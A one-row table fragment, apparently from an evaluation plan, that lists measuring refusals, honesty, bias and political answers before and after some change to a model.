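| Other behaviour changes | Measure refusals, honesty, several kinds of bias and political answers before and after |
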